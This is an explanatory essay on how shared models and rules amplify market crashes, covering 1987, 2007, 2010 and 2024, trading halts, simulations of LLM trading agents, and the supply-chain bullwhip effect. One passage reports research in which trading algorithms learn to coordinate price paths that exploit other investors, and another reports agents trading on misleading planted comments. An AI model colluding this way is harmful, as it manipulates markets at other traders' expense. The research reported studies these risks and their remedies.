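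The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, argued that a cascade between futures and shares was at most a brief technical adjustment (CFTC 1988). In its view, investors had changed their minds about what shares were worth, and this caused the cascade rather than resulting from it. The commission had some interest in this conclusion because, under the cascade theory, the futures market was to blame. But London's market was already down 10 per cent by midday on Monday, before New York opened, which supports the commission's view.

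Prices also failed to recover fully. The Dow closed at about 2,507 the day before the crash began and at 1,738 on Monday, and it later settled between 1,900 and 2,000, so roughly 70% of the fall lasted. If forced selling alone had caused the fall, prices should have returned to near their old level once it stopped. But portfolio insurance may also have caused some of the lasting fall, because pension funds that had bought extra shares relying on it no longer had that reason to hold them.

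Bad news and high prices probably started the fall, and portfolio insurance probably made it faster and temporarily deeper. The official figures are much better evidence that portfolio insurance had a large effect on Monday and Tuesday than that it caused the whole decline.

### Similar portfolios in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful quantitative hedge funds, which use statistical models to choose shares, reported record losses, although the wider share market was fairly calm. The funds that lost money had not all adopted one product. Many were "market-neutral", meaning they bought shares that their models rated highly and bet against shares rated poorly, so that a rise or fall in the whole market would make little difference to them.

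Hedge funds keep their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, reconstructed what a typical fund might have held. They ranked 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies, along with some smaller ones, on five well-known measures. Three compared a company's share price with its assets, earnings or cash flow. The other two, called momentum measures, tracked how fast its share price or earnings had been rising. For each measure, they simulated a portfolio that bought the top tenth of companies and bet against the bottom tenth.

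Funds of this kind borrow heavily because the gains on each position are small. A fund that used the measure based on assets, with positions worth eight times its own money, would have lost 24 per cent of that money between the morning of 1 August and the evening of 7 August. One that used price momentum would have lost about 31 per cent on 8 and 9 August alone. Without borrowing, all five portfolios were within 2 per cent of their value on the morning of 8 August by the evening of Monday 13 August.

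Khandani and Lo's explanation is that one or more large funds closed their positions quickly to raise cash or reduce their borrowing. To close its positions, a fund sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it has bet against, which moves prices against every fund with similar holdings.

A simple example shows why the other funds would then follow. A fund has £100 of its own money and positions worth £800. If it loses £24, it has £76 left, and its positions are more than ten times its own money. To get back to eight times its own money, it must close about £190 of its positions, nearly a quarter. That causes further losses at similar funds, which have to do the same. Prices soon returned to where they had been, but a fund that cut its positions at the bottom missed much of the recovery.

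Khandani and Lo tested how well a company's rank on the five measures explained how heavily its shares traded. Before July 2007, the ranks never explained more than 5 per cent of the differences in trading between companies. In early August they explained over 10 per cent, as one would expect if many funds were closing positions based on similar rankings.

There were also fewer traders willing to take the other side of a trade. By 26 July, trading $5,000 of a share moved its price as much as trading about $353,000 would have on 2 July. Khandani and Lo also simulated a simple market-maker, a trader who profits by buying shares that have just fallen and selling those that have just risen. This strategy was normally profitable, but it lost money on every trading day from 6 to 13 August. Khandani and Lo suspect that hedge funds acting as market-makers, which had no duty to stay in the market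 as official market-makers do, withdrew after the first losses.

An investor who bought in on 8 August and held for five days would have made about 8 per cent without extra borrowing. This suggests that prices had moved well away from what the shares were worth, since they would probably not have returned so soon if investors had changed their minds about the companies. Some of the losses may still have had an ordinary cause, because the three measures based on share prices had been doing badly since July, and companies that are cheap on those measures often suffer when credit is scarce.

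It is still unclear who started the selling. A bank's trading desk may have sold shares to cover losses on mortgages, or several funds may have separately decided to borrow less, without realising how many others held the same positions. Khandani and Lo call their evidence indirect and their conclusions speculative.

The funds' forecasts of risk failed badly. An earlier paper, Khandani and Lo's *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, quotes Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If price changes followed a bell curve, we wouldn't expect even one such move in the lifetime of the universe. The risk models relied on past price changes, which included few days when so many similar funds had sold at once.

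### An order paced by its own volume in May 2010

The crash of 6 May 2010 lasted about half an hour. The staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, published the official explanation that September, and it begins with one seller. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes their findings at length.

Markets were already unsettled that afternoon. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, standing orders to buy the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 share index, had dropped from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used an algorithm that was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume,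 regardless of price and with no time limit.

This rule is sensible on an ordinary day. Heavy trading usually means there are many buyers, so a seller can sell more without moving the price. But the trading volume also included the algorithm's own sales and every later resale of the same contracts between traders.

Suppose that other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the algorithm sells adds k contracts to the total, one for the sale itself and the rest as traders pass it on. If the algorithm sells s contracts in one minute, then in the next it sells

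0.09 × (10,000 + ks)

This response function has a slope of 0.09k. When the slope is below 1, the algorithm's sales settle at 900/(1 − 0.09k) contracts a minute.

| Contracts traded for each one sold (k) | Where the algorithm's selling settles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 989 a minute |
| 5 | 1,636 a minute |
| 10 | 9,000 a minute |
| 12 | It keeps growing until the order is complete |

When traders pass each contract on many times, the algorithm sells far more, even though no additional buyer wants to keep the contracts. FOW reports that high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, at one point traded 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The economist's blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) traces the crash to this loop.

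By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. Remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the morning's level. The exchange's computers then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Individual shares and funds kept falling for some minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

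Kirilenko and colleagues had confidential records of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices collapsed. These traders bought a little as the price fell, but they and slower market-makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the seller's order. On ordinary days, too, high-frequency traders tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before they fell, instead of holding on to what others wanted to sell.

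This evidence makes it hard to say that high-frequency traders started the crash by behaving unusually. It also shows that they were never likely to absorb such a large order, although they did much of the trading. Their trading volume was therefore a poor guide to how much a seller could expect the market to absorb.

The seller, Waddell & Reed, rejected the blame. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, it said it was one of about 250 firms trading the E-mini at the time, markets normally absorb such orders easily, and the price had risen during its sale. The timing supports the last point. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* says the whole order took 20 minutes, so the algorithm must have sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in about seven minutes after the pause, roughly twice as fast as before, while the price was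 recovering. Fast selling can explain the crash only if buyers were also missing, and they came back once trading had paused.

Others proposed different causes, several of which Kirilenko and colleagues list. One group of researchers found signs of trouble in the order flow hours before the crash. The data firm Nanex argued that the algorithm only offered contracts and waited for buyers, which would have put less pressure on the price. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the seller's trades and found that this was true of only half its orders. They suggested that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index had broken down. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, to make it look as though many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty the next year. Such orders could have helped drive buyers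 away, but they don't explain why prices fell so far in those minutes.

The official account still seems the best available description of how the fall accelerated, but it explains less convincingly why this order caused a crash when others of a similar size had not. Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, called the order a badly timed trade by someone who did not know how few buyers there were.

### The volatility spike of August 2024

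On 5 August 2024 Japan's Nikkei 225 index fell by 12.4 per cent, its worst day since October 1987. It rose by 10.2 per cent the next day. Many investors had been borrowing yen at low interest rates to buy higher-paying assets elsewhere, which is known as the carry trade. The yen rose after Japan raised interest rates and American employment figures were weaker than expected. Investors sold assets and bought yen to repay their loans, which pushed the yen up further.

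The same morning, the VIX jumped from its previous close of about 23 to more than 65 before the New York market opened. This index uses option prices to estimate how much American share prices will swing over the next month. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements concluded that much of the jump came from the way the index is calculated. It uses the midpoint between the prices at which dealers offer to buy and sell each option. If a dealer changes quotes of $1.00 and $1.20 to $1.00 and $3.00, the midpoint rises from $1.10 to $2.00 even if no one trades. Early that morning, dealers widened their quotes on rarely traded options.

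A fund that automatically sells shares when the VIX rises could therefore have sold because dealers had become cautious. If many funds had done so, the forecast of bigger swings would have helped cause them. This effect seems to have been limited in the United States, where the S&P 500 fell by about 3 per cent that day and the VIX closed below 40. Forced selling by investors with the same carry trade better explains most of what happened, particularly in Japan.

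In June 2026, Democrats on a US House committee sent the chair of the SEC 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions by AI trading agents, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). The questions were about a possible danger and did not attribute any crash to the agents.

### What trading halts have achieved

The most encouraging example of a trading halt is from 20 October 1987, the day after the worst of the crash. The Chicago exchange stopped trading in index futures from 12:15 pm until just after 1 pm. The halt kept most portfolio insurers from selling and removed the very low futures prices that had been frightening investors in shares. The Dow rose by 125 points in 45 minutes. When the futures market reopened, the insurers began selling again and the Dow lost nearly 100 points in half an hour.

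Companies were also announcing plans to buy back their own shares that day. But the halt likely had an effect, because the stock market turned up when the futures market closed and down when it reopened.

Other events of the same two days suggest that a halt can do harm. On Monday, the last 100 points of a long midday fall came after reports that the New York exchange might close, which gave anyone who believed them a reason to sell at once. On Tuesday morning the exchange stopped brokers from using its computer system to trade on the gap between shares and futures. The ban was meant to relieve pressure on shares, but it also removed buyers from the futures market, where prices fell by 27 per cent between 10:00 and 12:15. The task force concluded that shares, futures and options were really one market, and recommended that exchanges coordinate their halts.

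In 2010 a five-second trading pause was enough to stop the E-mini's fall. Almost no buy orders were left when the pause began, and the seller's algorithm kept running after it ended, so the pause seems to have worked by letting buyers return. However, no common rule paused trading in individual shares across all American exchanges, and some shares traded at absurd prices several minutes later.

Regulators then introduced such a rule, first as a trial and later in a form called Limit Up-Limit Down. It keeps each share's price within a band around its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Regulators also revised the market-wide halt, which now begins when the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent in a day.

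The rule for single shares had its first severe test on 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy led to heavy selling at the opening in New York. The SEC counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which people can buy and sell like shares. Traders normally keep the price of such a fund close to the value of the shares it holds. That morning, trading in many of those shares had not started or had paused, so traders could not tell what the funds were worth, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held. The rule prevented a repeat of the most absurd prices of 2010, but the separate pauses made it harder to price anything that depended on several shares.

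The halt for the whole market avoids this problem, but it can't reverse a fall that has a real cause. It took effect on four days in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. On 16 March the S&P 500 fell to the 7 per cent limit just after the opening, kept falling after the halt and closed 12 per cent down. A halt can also start too late. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market of AI agents, the pause for single shares never started in 300 runs with a fake headline.

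### Which crashes changed what the models had forecast

A model can be involved in a crash without having changed what it forecast. One test is whether the model would have been right if only one trader had used it.

Portfolio insurance passes this test. A single insured fund in 1987 could expect to find buyers and see only moderate price swings. Because so many funds acted on that expectation, there were too few buyers and the swings were enormous. This was the kind of self-defeating forecast Morgenstern had in mind, except that nobody announced it. Funds bought the same advice privately, and because so many followed it, the effect was the same as that of a public forecast.

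August 2007 is a mixed case. The funds' forecasts of which shares were good value had not obviously failed, since prices soon recovered. Their forecasts of risk failed because other funds held the same positions, and each fund's response to the higher risk increased it further for the others. But crowding alone could have caused most of this, because funds that held the same shares for different reasons, without using models, would also have hurt one another by selling together to repay loans. The shared research matters mainly because it probably led the funds to hold the same shares.

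The 2010 crash fails the test because the algorithm's rule went wrong with only one seller using it. The rule treated trading volume as independent of the algorithm's own sales. This is mechanical feedback, and more variety among traders' models would not have corrected the rule. The seller could have avoided the problem by subtracting its own trades from the total, setting a minimum price, or spreading the order over a day. Subtracting its own trades would have only partly helped, because the seller could not tell which of the other trades were the same contracts changing hands again.

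In August 2024, many investors held the same carry trade, and the jump in the VIX was largely a measurement error. Neither required a forecast that changed what it was forecasting, although a fund that traded on the VIX could have changed the volatility that the VIX forecasts.

Halts and slower selling could have helped in all four episodes, because in each one traders sold faster than buyers could absorb. Giving traders different models would have been most useful in 2007, but only if the models had led them to hold different shares. In 1987, funds with different forecasts of company profits would still have sold together if they had kept the same insurance formula. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, similarly found that shared rules for cutting risk caused market-wide selling in a simulation of AI financial advisers, while shared models did not.

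## Whether AI traders act more alike than people do

The insured funds of 1987 sold by a formula that other traders could work out in advance. An LLM agent, a large language model with tools for placing orders, has no such formula. It makes each decision from the prices, news and instructions it receives, so two agents could react quite differently to the same market fall. They could also react almost identically, because a few companies supply most of the models and train them on similar text.

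### How much AI agents trade

Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reported in May that customers of Robinhood, an American broker, would soon be able to let an agent trade shares from a separate account, using only the money they put into it. According to The Information, nobody has to approve each trade, and customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July. Wang and Saxena cite Robinhood's figure of more than 150,000 for September. The number has grown fast, but Robinhood has 27.7 million customers, or about 185 for each agent account. The figures also leave out the amount of money involved, which matters more for prices than the number of accounts.

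The Bank of England's October survey found that professional use is limited too. Far more people ask AI for advice and then place their own trades. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors in which 62 per cent used AI tools for investment decisions. If those tools give similar advice, their users could trade alike even if no AI agent places an order.

AI agents probably don't yet trade enough to move a whole market, so the evidence on how they would move one comes from experiments.

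### What capable models have in common

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading situations. The situations differed in how far the share's price was from its true value, its recent trend and volatility, and what analysts thought of it.

Any two sensible traders will buy a share that costs $100 and is worth $120, so the researchers removed that kind of agreement. For each model, they fitted a line relating its orders to the gap between value and price, and kept only the difference between each order and the line's prediction. If a model usually buys one share for every $2 of gap, the line predicts 10 shares at a gap of $20. If the model buys 13, the other 3 are a response to something else, such as the trend or the analysts. The researchers then measured how closely these differences matched in each of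 the 21 pairs of models.

More capable models matched more closely. A pair's average score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, together with whether one company made both models, explained 58 per cent of the variation in how closely pairs matched, but only the test score was statistically significant. Buying models from several companies may therefore do little to make traders more varied. Averaging any number of these models would cut the variance of the leftover part only to about half that of a single model, the same reduction as averaging two independent traders.

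The link with capability is less certain than the significance tests suggest, because each of the seven models appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Better models may also correlate more only because they are less erratic. A weak model that answers erratically will correlate poorly with every other model. Less erratic answers would raise the correlation without increasing the part the models share, and the floor under their average error would stay the same. Ross and colleagues measured that floor for all the models together, so their result can't show whether better models share more or are just less erratic.

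The researchers then simulated a market for one share, in which LLMs traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The share's true value moved from 100 to 120 and later to 90. When the LLMs received a reasonably accurate signal of that value, acting alike was useful. The average gap between price and value fell steadily as LLMs replaced random traders, for all three models tested. In a market with only LLM traders, the gap was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is the more capable model but traded more cautiously.

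In another version, every agent received eight comments in each round, all claiming that the signal overstated the share's value by 25 to 30 per cent. With only LLM traders, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Every order the agents placed pushed the price towards its true value when the comments were neutral, but only 42 per cent (for Sonnet) to 68 per cent of orders did so when the comments were misleading.

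This shows how a mistake grows with the number of agents that share it. But the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether they would follow instructions. It included no human traders, who might have done just as badly if all their sources had agreed.

### Copying and agreeing

Experiments at the Federal Reserve found that LLMs herded less than people. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic laboratory studies of herding with LLMs in place of the human subjects. In these studies, each trader has some private information about an asset and can also see what others have done. Traders herd if they ignore their own information and follow the others. The LLMs relied mainly on their private information, so Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could make price bubbles less common.

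These results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues, because copying other traders is different from agreeing with them. Suppose each of ten traders gets a private tip about whether a share will rise, and each tip has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If the first two tips are wrong, people who copy may all repeat the first two traders' mistake. Traders who stick to their own tips avoid this, and on average seven of the ten are right. Now suppose all ten get the same tip from the same news service. They still copy nobody, but they all trade the same way, and 30 per cent of the time they are all wrong.

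In the laboratory, each subject receives different information, whereas agents in a real market may read the same news. An LLM could therefore do well in the Federal Reserve's test and still act much like other agents in a real market.

The amount of copying also depends on an agent's instructions. When Hansen and Lee explicitly guided the LLMs to maximise profit, they could get them to herd in cases where following others was the best choice. People who give an agent money to invest are quite likely to give it the same instruction. Hansen and Lee add that such herding improves market discipline but could still affect financial stability, and that the LLMs had inherited some human biases. Liu (2025), discussing the paper at a Federal Reserve conference, said theory alone can't settle the matter, since AI might either avoid human biases or reproduce them. A Federal Reserve speech in November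 2025 also said that generative AI in trading could make the financial system more stable or less.

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) summarises mixed results from other laboratory markets. In one study, apparently *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), LLMs priced assets close to their true value and produced smaller bubbles than people do. In another, apparently *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), LLMs were not fully rational, in much the same way as people.

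The most direct comparison of agreement among LLMs with agreement among people comes from simple games outside finance. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) cites an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues that paired each of 16 LLMs with a copy of itself and rewarded the two for choosing differently. The copies still made the same choice 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people. On present evidence, LLMs seem to copy others less than people do but are worse at choosing differently from traders similar to themselves.

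### When a better model stops being an advantage

That weakness costs money when a trade is profitable only for those who avoid the crowd. Chong and colleagues tested this with the Minority Game, in which players choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Eleven LLM agents played, some using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest using the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent saw which side had won each of the last three rounds, and gained a point for a win or lost one for a loss.

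A short calculation predicts when the stronger model should lose its advantage. Suppose the weaker agents lean slightly towards one side and choose it with probability ½ + ε. A stronger agent notices this and chooses the other side with probability q. On average, each weaker agent adds 2ε to the crowd's side and each stronger agent takes away 2q − 1. If f is the share of stronger agents, the two effects balance when (1 − f) × 2ε = f × (2q − 1), which gives

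f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

Below this share, the side that the stronger agents prefer stays less crowded, so they win. Above it, that side becomes the more crowded one unless some of them switch sides. In the pilot, ε was about 0.039 and q about 0.737, so f* was 0.14, or between one and two agents out of eleven.

The table shows how many more points per round the stronger agents scored than the weaker ones. The predictions assume either that the stronger agents all follow the same rule or that they split between the sides as well as possible.

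| Stronger agents | Predicted if they act alike | Predicted if they divide | Measured | Measured with private random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| 2 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| 3 | −0.06 | +0.21 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| 6 | −0.30 | +0.36 | −0.33 | −0.24 |

The measured advantage disappeared at about the predicted point, and it had become a clear loss by the time six of the eleven agents (a share of 0.55) used the stronger model. When all eleven used it, each lost 0.40 points per round, compared with about 0.25 if all eleven had tossed coins.

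The last column comes from an attempt to make the agents less alike. Each agent received a private random number in every round, which it could use or ignore. This made the stronger agents' choices less correlated in groups of two and six, but it didn't restore their advantage. Judging by the logs, few choices seem to have followed the number.

Even agents that randomized properly would have needed to do so often. If the stronger agents toss a coin for a fraction r of their choices, each takes away only (1 − r)(2q − 1) from the crowd's side. With six stronger agents among eleven, the formula requires r to be at least 0.86. They would then choose at random six times out of seven and gain little from a better model.

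The pilot is very small, with one pair of models, one prompt, and one to three runs of each set-up. The lone agent's advantage of 0.11 is smaller than its standard error of 0.13. The loss with six agents is better supported, but it shows only that the six acted alike, because any six of eleven players who follow the same rule will form the majority and lose. They would have lost even if their rule had nothing to do with what the weaker agents were doing.

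### Varying the rules and slowing the sales

Kohli tried stronger randomness in the simulation of AI financial advisers by adding independent noise to each adviser's opinion of every share. The advisers traded far more, their clients lost money, and market-wide selling got slightly worse.

That simulation follows clients whose AI advisers choose shares and apply automatic risk rules. Some advisers cut a client's holdings when recent price swings are large, and others halve them after a loss of 15 per cent. Kohli used the daily returns of 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022 and added the price effect of the advisers' trades. When the advisers managed 5 per cent of the market, their trading lowered the share index by 1.4 per cent or more in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods. The table shows how various remedies change this figure.

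| Remedy | Change in the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI providers instead of one dominant one | none (± 5%) |
| Trades spread over 5 days | −24% (± 6) |
| Trades spread over 10 days | −36% (± 10) |
| Different risk limits for different clients | −52% (± 6) |
| A cap on the advisers' total trading on days of heavy selling | −35% (± 4) |
| Trades over 5 days, different limits and the cap together | −63% (± 4) |

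The three measures together removed nearly two-thirds of the effect, at no measurable cost to clients. Adding providers did not help because an adviser that prefers one share usually sells another to buy it, so shared opinions only move money between companies. A shared risk rule, however, causes advisers to sell shares in all the companies at once.

The best remedy also depended on the risk rule. Varying the limits worked well for rules based on price swings, since everyone sees the same swings and would otherwise react together. For rules based on losses, clients already reached their limits at different times, and spreading the sales over several days worked better.

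Having several providers did help when only one of them made a serious mistake. A provider's false pessimistic view lowered the index by about 1.05 per cent when it had 80 per cent of the clients, and by 0.19 per cent when it had 10 per cent. When every provider made the mistake, the index fell by about 1.2 per cent however the clients were divided. This is similar to the simulated market of Ross and colleagues in which all agents read the same comments. The three measures roughly halved the 1.2 per cent fall.

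Kohli also replayed past crises with advisers holding 10 per cent of the market, and fast crashes seem to be the main danger. The advisers deepened the fall of early 2020 by 8.6 percentage points. With the three measures, they deepened it by about 2.5 points, though that figure is very uncertain. They did not deepen the overall fall in 2008, because they sold early and bought back before the market reached its lowest point.

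The advisers in this simulation follow fixed rules and are not LLMs. Kohli based the similarity of their opinions partly on measurements by Ross and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent evidence that AI traders think alike.

### Limits outside the model

Wang and Saxena started by showing three LLMs a position of 300 shares in 108 market situations, three times each, and recording how often each model bought, sold or held. After an unconfirmed report of an official investigation into the company, all three usually sold everything. They responded differently to price changes alone. GPT-5.6 Luna did nothing. DeepSeek V4 Flash usually sold after a large fall if it was already losing money. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes sold in that case, but often bought after a fall if it had only just acquired the shares.

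Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in one share, with agents that made these choices at the measured rates. Without any agents, a large seller pushed the price down by 9.2 per cent, about as far as in the crash of May 2010. The price fell by 17.3 per cent with 400 DeepSeek agents and by 10.8 per cent with 400 Gemini agents, while Luna agents made no difference. The effect depended heavily on the choice of model, even though the three models had reacted similarly to bad news.

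A fixed limit in software outside the model stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3 per cent of its position. With this limit and a cap on the size of each position, the fall returned to 9.2 per cent for all three models. An automatic ten-minute freeze on the agents' orders after a sharp drop worked equally well. The pause that American exchanges apply to single shares was less effective, and the fall was still 12.9 per cent with the DeepSeek agents.

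An agent that reaches its limit stops trading but keeps its shares, which is important. When Wang and Saxena replaced the limit with a stop-loss, an order that sells automatically at a set loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. Each sale pushed other agents past their own limits, a risk that portfolio insurance had also posed. Faster decisions also deepened the fall, which grew to 35.9 per cent when DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four.

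In the simulation, the freeze protected investors when the share's true value fell, rather than trapping them in it. When the true value dropped by 8 per cent, 400 unrestricted agents pushed the price about 10 per cent below the new value, and many of them sold near the bottom. With the limits and the freeze, the price settled within 0.1 per cent of the new value. However, the freeze sometimes started unnecessarily in a calm hour, up to 2.4 times on average with the Gemini agents.

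Developers have been slow to add such limits. Wang and Saxena checked seven published trading systems with available code, and none enforced a loss or position limit outside the model.

### Speculators that learn to move together

AI traders can also learn to act together because it is profitable. The economists Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied algorithms that learn to trade by trial and error, and Goldstein (2026) summarised the results at the European Central Bank's annual forum. In their first study, the algorithms learned to compete less aggressively, and so earned more than they would in a competitive market. When there was little random trading, they did this by reacting to price moves that revealed an aggressive rival. When there was a lot, they did so by mistake, giving up aggressive strategies too readily. In both cases, shares became harder to trade and prices less informative.

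*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* goes further and considers algorithms that plan ahead. Its market has three groups:

- Positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.
- Arbitrageurs, who trade against wrong prices but have limited means.
- A few informed speculators, who know what the asset is worth.

Suppose a share is worth £100. The speculators buy together and push it to £105, and the positive-feedback investors take the rise as a good sign and push it to £112. The speculators then sell to them together, and the price falls back. A speculator who tried this alone might not move the price enough, and the arbitrageurs can't afford to stop the group. According to Goldstein, the algorithms learn to coordinate on price paths that benefit them. This resembles Hall's fear of an algorithm that forecasts other traders.

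In the other experiments, agents acted alike because they had similar training or read the same news. Giving these speculators different models or news would not remove their reason to cooperate, and a loss limit would rarely stop a trader who is making money. But limits on ordinary investors' agents could help indirectly. The DeepSeek agents that sold into a falling market acted as positive-feedback investors, and speculators would have less to gain if there were fewer of them. The Wharton algorithms are much simpler than LLMs, and the results do not show whether LLM agents would discover the same strategy in a real market.

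### From simulated markets to real ones

All these simulations have to assume how the other traders behave. In Ross and colleagues' market they buy and sell at random, and in Wang and Saxena's they buy at a fixed rate whenever the price is too low. Real traders would learn to expect the agents' sales. They might wait to buy the shares cheaply, which would limit the fall in price, or sell before the agents do, as some traders did in 1987, which would deepen it.

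The size of the simulated crashes is therefore a poor guide to the size of real ones. The 400 agents held 120,000 shares worth about $12 million, in a market about as deep as that for a thinly traded share. Producing the same effect in a heavily traded share would take many more agents. Comparisons between remedies are more reliable, because Kohli and Wang and Saxena both tested them against the same random events. Loss limits and varied risk rules would probably help in a real market too, though not necessarily by the same amount.

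Results about particular models can also go out of date. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that LLM agents do not reliably repeat a decision when given the same inputs, and that suppliers can update a model while a firm is using it.

There is also less evidence than it seems that AI agents trade well. This matters because Hall's route to monoculture begins with an algorithm that outperforms people. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which the risk-adjusted returns of LLM trading agents fell by 51 to 62 per cent when the agents were tested on dates after their training data ended. The models may have memorised what happened to prices before then. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 studies of complete trading systems and found that only 47 explicitly included trading costs.

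Live records could answer the question better than any of these experiments, and brokers would not have to reveal any client's trades. Suppose brokers add up the daily net purchases of 1,000 accounts, each scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of 1. As with the shops' forecast errors, correlation raises the variance of the total, from 1,000 if the accounts trade independently to 100,900 if their average correlation is 0.1, so even a slight tendency to act alike would be easy to see. Kohli shows that brokers could add enough noise to the total to protect each client and still measure the variety among traders with a typical error of 0.2 per cent for 100,000 clients.

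American bank supervisors have no standard for this yet, because their April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes AI agents, according to Ren and colleagues. But Robinhood already keeps each agent's trades in a separate account, so it could compare the correlation among the agents' trades with the correlation among the same customers' own trades on the same days.

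## How forecasts enlarge order swings in supply chains

The firms in a supply chain affect one another in sequence, unlike traders who act alike and all push the same price at once. A shop forecasts what its customers will buy and places an order. Its supplier uses that order to forecast demand and places its own order, and so on back to the factory. The shop's forecast therefore changes the demand that its supplier is trying to forecast, even if it has no effect on the shop's customers.

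Babies use nappies at a steady rate. When Procter & Gamble examined orders for its Pampers nappies, it found that shop sales varied only moderately, but distributors' orders varied much more, and its own orders to suppliers such as 3M varied more still. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) reports that the company called this the bullwhip effect. These swings force factories to work overtime in some weeks and stand idle in others, and fill warehouses with unwanted stock.

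The same three researchers explained the effect mathematically in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997). They began with a shop that never updates its forecast, can always get what it orders after a fixed delay, pays no fee for placing an order and faces a constant price. The cheapest policy for this shop is to order each week exactly what it sold the week before, so its orders vary no more than its sales. Dropping the four conditions one at a time gives four causes of the bullwhip effect:

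- Forecast updating: after a busy week, the shop expects more busy weeks and orders extra stock for them.
- Shortage gaming: the shop expects its supplier to ration goods, so it orders more than it needs.
- Order batching: each order costs money to place, so the shop orders several weeks' goods at once.
- Price changes: the shop stocks up during a discount and then orders little until that stock has gone.

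Batching and price changes can enlarge order swings even if nobody updates a forecast, so a bullwhip effect does not prove that forecasts are influencing demand.

### What one busy week does to orders

Many shops follow an order-up-to rule. Each week the shop adds its stock on hand to the goods it has ordered but not received, subtracts anything it owes customers, and orders enough to bring the total to a target. If the target never changes, the order equals last week's sales.

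Now suppose the shop sets its target at two weeks of forecast demand and forecasts demand by averaging the last four weeks' sales. It normally sells 100 cases a week, but one week it sells 120. The average rises by 5 and the target by 10, so the shop orders 130 cases to replace the 120 it sold and reach the new target. Four weeks later the busy week drops out of the average, the target falls by 10, and the shop orders only 90, so its orders have varied by 40 cases while its sales varied by 20.

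Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, worked out how large these swings are in general. Let L be the number of weeks of demand that the target covers, which depends on how long deliveries take, and let p be the number of weeks in the average. The average changes by the difference between the newest week's sales and those of the week that drops out, divided by p. The target changes by L times as much. So

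order = (1 + L/p) × newest week's sales − (L/p) × sales p weeks earlier

If sales in different weeks are independent, the variances of the two terms add, and

order variance / demand variance = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

When L is 2, the ratio is 2.5 for a four-week average and 1.48 for a ten-week average. Faster deliveries also lower the ratio. If L falls from 2 to 1, it drops from 2.5 to about 1.6 for the four-week average.

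The formula is a lower bound, because most shops also hold safety stock and adjust it when their sales seem to become more or less predictable. Simchi-Levi's lecture notes, *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, add a term for this when demand is normally distributed. A shop that holds enough safety stock to avoid running out about 98 per cent of the time would have a ratio of at least 3 instead of 2.5. The mathematics also assumes that a shop can return unwanted goods for free, but simulations suggest that this assumption matters little.

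When average demand is constant, a longer average gives steadier orders and a more accurate forecast. But it also takes longer to reflect a lasting change in demand. If sales rise permanently from 100 to 120 cases, a ten-week average takes ten weeks to catch up.

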